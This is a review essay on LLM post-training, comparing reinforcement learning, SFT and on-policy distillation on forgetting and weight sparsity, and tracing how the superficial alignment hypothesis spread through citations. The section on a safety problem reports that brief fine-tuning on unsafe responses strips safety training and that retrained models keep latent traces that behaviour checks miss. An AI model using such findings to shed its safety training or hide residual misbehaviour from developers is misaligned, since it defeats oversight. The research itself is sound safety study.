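Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of publicly released models before and after each stage of post-training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They conjectured that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights mainly because it trains on text to which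 the model already assigns high probability, so the model needs to change little to learn from it.

Mukherjee and colleagues count off-policy methods such as DPO as reinforcement learning, and one of these methods left 96% of the weights unchanged, the highest share in the study. They explain that such models have usually been through SFT on similar data first, so the stored text is already familiar. When they ran DPO on unfamiliar text, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same, while SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% unchanged. The share of unchanged weights therefore follows how familiar the text is, not whether the current model wrote it. But many of these comparisons used finished models from different developers, whose training settings they couldn't always find out.

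*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found a simpler explanation for the unchanged weights in rounding. Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Near 0.02, the values this format can represent are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 rounds to no change. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Reinforcement learning had made small changes throughout the weights, and bfloat16 had rounded most of them away.

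Mukherjee and colleagues retrained a model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got almost exactly the same model as before. Rounding may explain this result too. Freezing the other weights should make little difference if rounding would have canceled most of their updates anyway.

### Learning a new task without losing old ones

A model can lose old abilities as it learns a new task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but with SFT they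 fell as the new skill improved, most sharply in mathematics.

The SFT examples for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for science from GPT-4o, so the text was fixed in advance and written by much stronger models from other families. On the science task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared two methods that used the model's own answers with two that used stored ones. One method of each kind also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, so learning from wrong answers wasn't the reason. This is good evidence that the source of the text mattered, but it doesn't show whether the stored answers caused more forgetting because they were fixed in advance or because their style was unfamiliar to the model.

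Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL divergence. They illustrate this with a small network that is shown a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives "0" a probability of 10%, "4" a probability of 30%, and odd digits the remaining 60%. Removing the odd digits and rescaling the rest gives 25% and 75%. This is the closest distribution that is always right, with a divergence of 0.92 when averaged over the new model's outputs. SFT on labels that always say "0" would also make the network always right, but the divergence would be 2.30. Reinforcement learning tends toward the closer solution because it reweights answers the model already gives.

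The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the labels that would keep the small network closest to its starting point. When they used those labels for SFT, the network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also did as well as reinforcement learning. The network being trained did not write its own examples in either case. On their account, then, on-policy sampling is only one way to stay close to the starting model.

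Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT examples were correct answers by Llama 3.3 70B. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in percentage points, where a negative loss means a slight improvement:

| Task trained on | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | RL: gain on task | RL: average loss elsewhere |
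|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Some of the SFT losses may reflect a change in how the model responds more than a loss of ability. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero. A model would get such a score if it answered everything as a puzzle, the way the model trained on chess records answered nearly every request with a chess game.

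Chen and colleagues checked two other differences between the methods. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler algorithm, which doesn't compare each answer with its group's average, learned less but still forgot little.

They also tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, and the model still forgot a great deal. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and reached at least about the same accuracy as SFT on the larger model's answers. They tested these refreshed answers on two Qwen models and two tasks. This is the best evidence that writing new answers during training can reduce forgetting, because the model wrote its own examples in both cases.

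Chen and colleagues' results also count against divergence as a complete explanation. Across their runs on two small models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on exam questions, SFT on its own earlier answers caused less divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers, but more forgetting: it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9.

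They also found that forgetting depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In SFT on the model's own earlier answers, a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

### Distillation and the two directions of KL

To isolate the effect of who writes the answers, an experiment has to keep the training signal the same. Distillation can do this if the stronger model, or "teacher", gives a probability for every possible next token at each position in an answer. Training then moves the weaker "student" model's probabilities toward the teacher's. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes them, and the teacher supplies probabilities for the student's text, including any mistakes in it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation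 of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 all used on-policy distillation.

KL divergence can compare the teacher's probabilities T with the student's S in either direction:

forward KL = Σ T(v) log[T(v)/S(v)]

reverse KL = Σ S(v) log[S(v)/T(v)]

Both sums run over every possible next token v. Forward KL is large when the student neglects a token the teacher likes, and reverse KL is large when the student favors a token the teacher dislikes. Suppose a sentence begins "She sat down on the" and only three words can follow:

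| | sofa | couch | fridge | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | | |
| Student who nearly always picks "sofa" | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Student who spreads its choices | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL favors the second student, which covers both good words but often produces "fridge" by mistake, while reverse KL favors the first, which makes few mistakes but almost never produces one of the good words.

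The measures also differ in how strongly they correct the student. With forward KL, the gradient for a token's score is S(v) − T(v), so for the first student's "couch" it is 0.01 − 0.49 = −0.48. With reverse KL, the gradient is S(v) times the difference between log[S(v)/T(v)] and the total reverse KL, or about −0.045 for "couch". The correction toward the missing word is therefore about a tenth as strong with reverse KL. Reverse KL can also produce very large updates when the student assigns substantial probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none.

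Lambert's RLHF textbook explains that SFT minimizes forward KL to its target, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes reverse KL, which can abandon good alternatives. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this makes reinforcement learning forget more, and found that it depends on the starting model. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two humps in a probability distribution. If the model started with one hump, reverse KL moved it away from the old knowledge and caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. If the model started with two, reverse KL could move one to the new task and leave the other alone. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was very far away. They think real language models are closer to the two-hump case, but the simulation can't establish that.

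### Changing one thing at a time

People usually pair on-policy text with reverse KL and off-policy text with forward KL, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the text's source from that of the KL direction. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested all four combinations, each at two learning rates. Their main student, Llama 3.2 1B, learned medical questions, science questions or arithmetic puzzles from Llama 3.1 8B models that the researchers had first trained on the same task. They ran each setting three times, for 150 updates per run.

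The best average accuracy over the three tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. With forward KL, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% regardless of the learning rate and which model generated the text, while with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%.

Forgetting and sparsity depended mainly on the learning rate. In this table, each range covers both sources of text and both directions of KL:

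| | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on seven other benchmarks | changed by at most 1.3 points | fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points |
| Weights that stayed the same | 85.3% to 89.6% | 51.9% to 60.0% |

At the higher learning rate, the students that trained on their own text lost at least as much of their old abilities as the others did, which is evidence against the idea that on-policy text protects those abilities. In a test on the puzzles at several learning rates, off-policy training caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison. In the main experiment, off-policy training also left at least as many weights unchanged in every matched comparison. With forward KL, the student could learn the tasks about equally well at the lower rate, so learning them didn't require forgetting.

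The pattern held for a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters. It also held when Piskorz and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from one sampled token at each position instead of the teacher's full probabilities. Training with this estimate is almost ordinary SFT when it uses forward KL and the teacher's text, so the finding probably isn't limited to distillation with full probabilities.

### Where the student's own text helped

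On-policy text did improve generalization to harder puzzles. Piskorz and colleagues trained students to reach a target number by combining three given numbers, then tested them with four. Students trained on more on-policy text had 10% to 15% higher accuracy under both directions of KL, and the Qwen student showed a similar trend. This is much cleaner evidence than the original card game provided, because the teacher's signal was the same whoever wrote the text.

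The advantage did not reliably last. The researchers then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, and the best final results came from students trained on the teacher's text, although those students had started near zero.

The source of the text also mattered a great deal with reverse KL. On the medical questions at the lower learning rate, students trained with reverse KL reached 69.3% accuracy when they used their own text and 5.7% when they used the teacher's, though accuracy varied widely across the runs on the teacher's text. Reverse KL barely corrects tokens to which the student gives little probability, and the teacher's text contains many of them. A developer who tried only reverse KL could easily conclude that training on the student's own text is essential.

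Students may also do better when trained on their own text if answers are long, since small departures from the teacher's text can accumulate. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL reached the highest accuracy, 59.0%, up from 53.1% before training. But Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once and reported the best checkpoint from each run. Forgetting still depended mostly on the learning rate.

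### Why learning rate can't explain everything

The distillation results don't fully explain why SFT forgot more than reinforcement learning in the earlier studies. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried SFT at learning rates as low as the lower rate Piskorz and colleagues used, and SFT still forgot more. Chen and colleagues used an even lower rate for their 8B model, which still lost up to 38.5 points. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between models of different sizes, but a low rate evidently doesn't always prevent forgetting.

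Distillation also leaves out an important part of reinforcement learning. The teacher corrects every token, whether or not the answer is right, while a verifiable reward scores only the whole answer. Fu and colleagues trained students on a single mathematics problem and found that distillation worked as well on a problem the student never solved as on one it nearly always solved. A reward for correct answers would teach nothing if every attempt failed. In a direct comparison on one problem, distillation improved the student's general mathematics scores more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did. The source of the text may matter less when a teacher provides this much guidance than when the model has to discover good answers for itself. Piskorz and colleagues also tested only students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

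Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained reasoning models without a teacher to reach their answers in fewer tokens. The model wrote new answers for each update, and rejection fine-tuning kept only the correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5B model's answers shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. A 7B model's answers became about 70% shorter, and its accuracy went from 73.3% to 72.8%.

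They then repeated the 7B model's training with the same filter and number of problems, but had the model write new answers only once every 50 updates. On MATH-500, this version shortened its answers only modestly and lost substantial accuracy. Stale answers tend to be longer because the model wrote them before it had learned to be brief. That could explain the smaller reduction in length, but it doesn't explain the lost accuracy.

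Zhao and colleagues call this version "off-policy", but the text was still the model's own, so the experiment tests whether the text needs to be recent, not whether another model's text would work. Recency mattered less in Lanchantin and colleagues' preference training on mathematics, where samples up to a hundred updates old worked as well as new ones. The loss may explain the difference, since SFT on filtered answers has no rejected responses to learn from, but neither study tested this.

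### Separate verdicts

Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, in two model families and on several tasks, but they tested only models of at most 8 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether on-policy data is the reason. Refreshing a model's own answers reduced forgetting in SFT, but replacing the teacher's text with the student's didn't reduce it in distillation. A decisive experiment would train models with a sparse reward, vary the age and source of the answers at several learning rates, and compare models that had learned the task equally well.

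Two findings overturn the claim that on-policy training causes sparse weight changes. Off-policy methods can leave just as many weights unchanged, and the sparsity vanished when Shenfeld and colleagues stored the weights at higher numerical precision.

Training on a model's own outputs (on-policy data) improved generalization to harder arithmetic puzzles in two small student models, which confirms the generalization claim within narrow limits. The broader slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes is undecided, because the experiment behind it also changed the reward and let one method revise its answers.

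## How the explanations spread and which research they directed

A hypothesis can come to look like a finding, without any new experiment, if later papers state it more strongly than its source did. The classic study of this is in biomedicine, where the neurologist Steven Greenberg published a map in 2009 of 242 papers and 675 citations concerning one belief, that the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease produce a protein called beta amyloid, which then injures them. Authors had neglected studies that weakened the belief, papers with no data on it had multiplied the citations, and some authors had turned a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it as one. Greenberg found the same distortions in funded grant applications, where researchers sometimes used them to justify their requests for funding.

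A few restatements of the explanations for post-training can show what kinds of change occur. They can't show how common the changes are, because they were chosen as examples and don't form a representative sample. Measuring that would require a map like Greenberg's.

### From "we hypothesize" to "demonstrated"

Zhou and colleagues express varying confidence in the superficial alignment hypothesis in the paper that introduced it. In the introduction, they write, "We hypothesize that alignment can be a simple process." In the abstract, they say their results "strongly suggest" that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and in the evaluation section they say LIMA's success "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But they never varied what the model had learned in pretraining.

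*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) calls LIMA "a key empirical foundation" that "demonstrated" that 1,000 examples are enough for alignment. It drops the hedge and doesn't discuss what counts as enough. But the same passage cites work in which more data kept helping, and the paper later argues that reasoning may not be so superficial. Its authors evidently knew the claim was disputed, even though they described LIMA as having settled it.

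The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) turns a possibility into a premise within one paragraph. It first offers "one possible explanation" for success with little data, which is that a model learns to produce correct responses in pretraining but may give them low probability. It then introduces the hypothesis with the verb "suggests". The next sentence begins "Since the core abilities and knowledge of the model are already established" and concludes that a small fine-tuning effort can be enough. A few pages later the textbook is cautious again, noting that it's hard to judge what a model still has to learn from fine-tuning when nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining data.

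An online course built on the textbook turns the paragraph into exercises. 1Cademy's *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* defines the hypothesis as a theory, then says that it "explains why" alignment needs little data. In one exercise, a surprisingly small dataset has turned a model into a helpful assistant, and the student must choose the most accurate explanation according to the hypothesis. In another, a model summarizes legal documents badly until its developers train it on 500 examples, and the student must explain what role the training played. These are fair questions about what the hypothesis implies, but a student could easily conclude that success with 500 examples confirms it, even though a small dataset can also teach a model new facts.

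Restating a claim can also broaden it. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) write that Gudibande and colleagues "found" that models mostly learn style, not facts, from supervised fine-tuning. Gudibande and colleagues mainly studied models trained to imitate ChatGPT, and training on questions like those in the test did raise their model's score on factual questions.

Li and colleagues don't cite LIMA. They call the general view that models acquire their knowledge in pretraining "widely argued", then cite a study by researchers who happened to share it. Anyone tracing the hypothesis through citations of LIMA would miss Li and colleagues' paper.

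Hedges are not always lost over time. Three and a half years after LIMA, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still says that Zhou and colleagues "hypothesized" that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge. But it states without a hedge that training on a smaller, more general set of examples improves generalization. LIMA found that more varied prompts and better answers helped, and that more data of the same kind did not. These findings aren't evidence that a smaller set is better than a larger one of equal quality and variety.

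A hedged restatement can also be one-sided. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) write that the hypothesis "posits" a change in style more than in core capabilities. In the same paragraph, they list several findings that agree with it and none that disagree, although Raghavendra and colleagues had called it "at best, an over-simplification" in 2024. Greenberg would have counted this as citation bias, but one paragraph in a paper on another subject is weak evidence of bias.

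More cautious accounts were available throughout. For *OpenScholar* (2024), a system that answers questions from the scientific literature, an expert wrote a sample answer on whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is true. The expert described LIMA's results, mentioned the follow-up studies and said that the matter "remains an open question". Chen and colleagues point out that aligning a model with a few examples or a prompt shows only that superficial methods work to some degree.

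### A background sentence and its citations

Researchers have also come to state more strongly that models must learn from their own outputs. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model from the company ServiceNow, says in its background section that the effectiveness of reinforcement learning "hinges on on-policy data", without citing a source. It then makes the more careful claim that off-policy data can degrade learning because a model's output is highly sensitive to its weights, and cites three papers. All three discuss problems with off-policy data, but none shows that reinforcement learning depends on on-policy data, and one concludes the opposite.

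In one of the three, Tajwar and colleagues studied a different kind of training, preference training, and found that fresh samples helped mainly when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses.

The second, *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026), begins with a result that supports the warning. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, the common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. They stored each answer for a set number of updates before training the model on it. As the delay rose toward 256 updates, the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

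Removing clipping, the limit on each update, made training on the old answers go much better, at times as well as training on fresh ones, before it collapsed. The old answers had evidently contained enough information, but clipping had been blocking updates on tokens where the model's predictions were uncertain, which tend to be the tokens it can learn most from.

Zheng and colleagues replaced clipping with a limit on an average. If r is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, their method drops the most extreme tokens until

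average of (log r)² ≤ 0.04

If 100 tokens are subject to this limit, and eight of them have doubled in probability while the rest haven't changed, each of the eight contributes (log 2)², or 0.48. The average over all 100 is 0.038, low enough that all of them stay in. Clipping at 20% would have blocked further increases for all eight. Models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters trained with the new rule performed as well as models trained on-policy, while learning from answers at least 256 updates old.

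The third citation is the awkward one. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, write that "being on-policy is not necessary for RL post-training". They start from the same formula as DPO, but with π_old, the model that wrote the answers, in place of the starting model. The best possible model π* for a reward r then satisfies

β log[π*(y|x)/π_old(y|x)] = r(x,y) − V(x)

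for every answer y. V(x) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the sampled answers. Training makes the left side, computed for the current model, as close as possible to the right. Suppose two of four answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1. V is then 0.62. The target for a right answer is 0.38, which means making it 1.46 times as likely as it was under π_old, and the target for a wrong answer is −0.62, or 0.54 times as likely.

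Each target refers to the model that wrote the answer, so it stays valid however much the current model has changed. In programming experiments, Ritter and colleagues let the copy that wrote the answers fall up to 400 updates behind the current model. The resulting model matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a version of GRPO, after generating about a third as many answers. Their method also beat a GRPO baseline on three sets of competition mathematics problems.

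Both methods still train the model on its own earlier answers. Their results are evidence against the need for fresh samples, but they do not test whether another model's text would work as well.

Other results support Pardinas and colleagues' warning. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) tested three standard algorithms on Qwen3-8B-Base and found that all three lost accuracy as the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. The paper's correction helped at every level but didn't stop the decline. A fair background sentence would therefore be that common algorithms lose accuracy when they train on old answers, but at least two newer ones have avoided most or all of the loss.

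*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) is clearer about the idea's status, calling it a "general belief". (Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right.) Its method stayed stable through 24 updates on the same batch of answers. This seems to contradict the belief, but the paper argues that it doesn't, because the method corrects for old data with a weight that doesn't depend on the current model. This explains the stability well, but if every method that can handle old data counts as a special case, no result could disprove the belief.

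Pardinas and colleagues use their sentence to introduce PipelineRL, a system that two of them had helped build. It loads new weights while the model is still generating answers, which keeps those answers nearly on-policy. The system is useful even if only the weaker claim is true, because answers from older weights do harm training with the algorithms most people use. None of the paper's main results depends on the stronger wording. That may be why it got through, since reviewers and readers have little reason to check a background sentence.

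The language used to describe elicitation is similarly loose. Ritter and colleagues open their paper by saying that reinforcement learning "unlocks" reasoning, and in the next sentence they say that reasoning abilities "emerge naturally" from it. "Unlocks" implies that the abilities were already there, while "emerge naturally" could equally mean that training produced them.

### Why Llama 2's developers stopped at 27,540 examples

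An explanation directs research only when researchers act because of it. Even if a team does what an explanation suggests soon after it appears, the team may have had other reasons.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) came out two months after LIMA and seems to be an early example of its influence. Its section on SFT data is titled "Quality Is All You Need". The developers started with public instruction data but found much of it poor and too uniform. They set aside millions of these examples in favor of a much smaller number that they had commissioned, and the model improved notably. They stopped at 27,540 examples because they judged that tens of thousands were enough.

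Meta's report gives its own results as the reason and cites LIMA only as "similar in spirit". Some of the LIMA team also worked at Meta, so ideas may have passed between the teams, but the report doesn't present the hypothesis as a motive. Its results don't test the hypothesis either, because the new data differed from the old in quality as well as quantity.

The developers then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. They concluded that their annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers. They eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every SFT example, and the accuracy of their reward models was still rising with more data. Citing Llama 2 as proof that post-training needs little data ignores these comparisons.

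Meta used a small, carefully checked dataset again in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this time for the versions of Llama 3 that handle images. People or Meta's best models had rewritten and verified every example, and the developers used the set for a final round of DPO. Human ratings improved significantly and benchmark scores held up, as one would expect if the training mainly changed style. However, the steady benchmark scores are less surprising because the developers chose which checkpoints to keep purely by those scores. Their stated aim was to improve responses, and they did so without needing a theory of where the model's abilities came from.

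Cost is a plausible motive for much of the interest in small datasets, since a university group that can afford only 1,000 examples has good reason to hope that they are enough. *Foundations of Large Language Models* introduces the subject by noting that FLAN, a collection of 1,836 tasks, has 15 million examples and that training on so many is expensive. It then presents LIMA as a way to save compute.

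### One hypothesis, two research programs

*LIMO* (2025) was clearly motivated by the explanation. It hypothesizes that a model with enough mathematical knowledge from pretraining needs only a few worked solutions to reason well. To test the role of pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same examples. Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data had more and better mathematics and code, did far better than Qwen1.5 on the 2024 AIME and MATH-500.

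The comparison doesn't isolate pretraining, though, because the researchers started from the chat version of one model and the instruction-tuned version of the other, which had already had different post-training. MATH-500 is also a poor test for this family, since at least one Qwen2.5 model had memorized much of it. A model that starts out better will usually finish better, so the gain from the examples matters more than the final score. A cleaner experiment would give the same worked solutions to successive pretraining checkpoints of one open model.

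Not everyone followed LIMO in using small sets. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million prompts for the SFT stage of Olmo 3's reasoning model, two and a half years after LIMA. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that reasoning kept improving with more examples, which is a good reason for a group with enough compute to use many. For a group with little compute, a small set that gives much of the gain may still be the better choice.

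The same hypothesis has also served as an argument for working on pretraining, because if abilities come from pretraining, that is the stage to improve. Zitong Yang, who had co-written the paper on s1, another small reasoning dataset, turns to pretraining in the Stanford dissertation *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). The chapter opens with a section on reasoning from few examples, followed by a discussion headed "pretraining as the foundation of capability". It then describes a method in which a model generates extra pretraining text from a fixed supply of human writing. Yang's abstract also gives a motive unrelated to post-training, namely that human writing is finite.

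From the idea that the base model already has the abilities, LIMO concludes that a little post-training is cheap and effective, and Yang that it can't take a model very far. Which conclusion a researcher prefers depends on what training costs and how good the available base models are. Both are compatible with the belief that most recent gains come from post-training, since a cheap stage can supply most of the improvement on a given base model without being the source of its abilities.

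Pardinas and colleagues also wanted a starting model that no developer had already trained with reinforcement learning and whose earlier training was fully documented, so that they could attribute changes to their own training. They rejected Qwen3 because its developers describe its data only in general terms. This is a sensible precaution after the trouble with random rewards on Qwen models, but earlier SFT had already taught their model to write out its reasoning.

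### Reasons for using fresh samples

Llama 2's developers also used iterative preference training, collecting new comparisons every week with the latest versions of the model. They say they did this because the chat model's answers, as they improved, became less like those the reward model had been trained on, which could quickly make its scores less accurate. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of short, clumsy answers may score long, polished ones inaccurately. The practice also fits the idea that a model should learn from its own outputs, but that isn't the reason the developers give.

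The developers used off-policy text to train the smaller versions of the chat model itself. Only the 70-billion-parameter version generated several answers to each prompt, and the developers trained every version on the answers that the reward model scored highest.

Relying on the most recent samples even caused a problem. The third RLHF version learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. The developers then added the best answers from all earlier versions and report considerable improvement. They give no figures, so this is only weak evidence that the older data remedied the forgetting.

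A developer's choice of method is, by itself, weak evidence of their motives. For example, the developers of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 may have used on-policy distillation because they believed that training on a model's own text prevents forgetting, or equally because they valued the teacher's correction of every token. Either reason would lead to the same choice, so the method's popularity is no evidence for one over the other.

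The time needed to generate fresh samples has led other researchers to study training on old ones. Zheng and colleagues mention software tasks in which one attempt can take more than 80 rounds of interaction and over 100 minutes. A learner that waits for fresh attempts would be idle most of that time. They give this delay as their reason for studying how much a model can learn from old answers, and it led them to run a better test of the on-policy claim than most of its supporters had.

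### Training on facts the model half knows

Goldberg's post helped popularize the argument that imitation teaches a model to make things up, which implies that SFT data should avoid facts the model doesn't know. Li and colleagues state this constraint and then try to loosen it. They used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort questions by how reliably the model answered them, and first trained only on those it sometimes got right. They then sorted the questions again, and a second round of training could include some facts that had been too unfamiliar for the first. To limit forgetting, they mixed in a fifth of the facts the model knew well.

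After the first round, about 10,400 facts from the two least familiar groups had moved up, although none had been in the training data. But the sorting relies on random samples, and about 5,300 such facts moved up when Li and colleagues tested the original model twice. Chance may therefore explain about half of the effect.

The explanation led to a workable method, but the second round raised accuracy on new test questions only slightly, from 33.0% to 33.8% for Qwen2 7B and from 39.2% to 39.6% for Llama 3 8B. The abstract instead reports a 24% increase in knowledge acquired. That figure compares the number of training facts that became well known after two rounds with the number after one, so it partly measures how well the model learned its training set.

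### A safety problem behind the theory

Huang and colleagues studied how shallow alignment is because a little further fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. They trained base models to respond safely and then trained them on unsafe responses. The safe behavior disappeared quickly, no matter how long the safety training had lasted.

A third stage of the experiment complicated this apparently strong support for calling alignment superficial. Huang and colleagues took models whose behavior had returned to roughly its original level and trained them on the safe responses again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned, so the original training had left an effect that their behavior no longer showed. Models trained to misbehave and then corrected likewise relearned the misbehavior faster. A developer who checks only behavior could mistake such a model for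 one that had never been trained to misbehave.

### A useful overstatement and a delayed test

An explanation can be too strong and still suggest a good method. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can't give a model reasoning abilities beyond those it started with, because it trains the model only on its own outputs. This is doubtful as a general claim, since Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model learned shortcuts that its pretraining data never contained. But it holds when every attempt at a problem fails, because the model then learns nothing from that problem.

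Yan and colleagues' remedy, called LUFFY, mixes outside solutions with the model's own attempts. In the simplest version of the calculation, a group of seven failures and one correct outside solution has an average reward of 0.125. Subtracting this average gives the outside solution a score of 0.875 and each failure −0.125, so the model has something to learn from. A further adjustment keeps the model from copying the outside solutions too rigidly. LUFFY trained weak models in cases where ordinary RLVR failed completely. That result supports the method even if reinforcement learning can create new abilities elsewhere.

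Showing that an explanation delayed a test is harder, because there is no paper to cite for a test that nobody ran. The best candidate is probably the belief that RLHF had narrowed text-davinci-002's outputs, since people who thought they knew the cause had little reason to ask how OpenAI had trained the model. But outsiders also lacked the RLHF model they needed for a comparison, which was released only after janus's essay.
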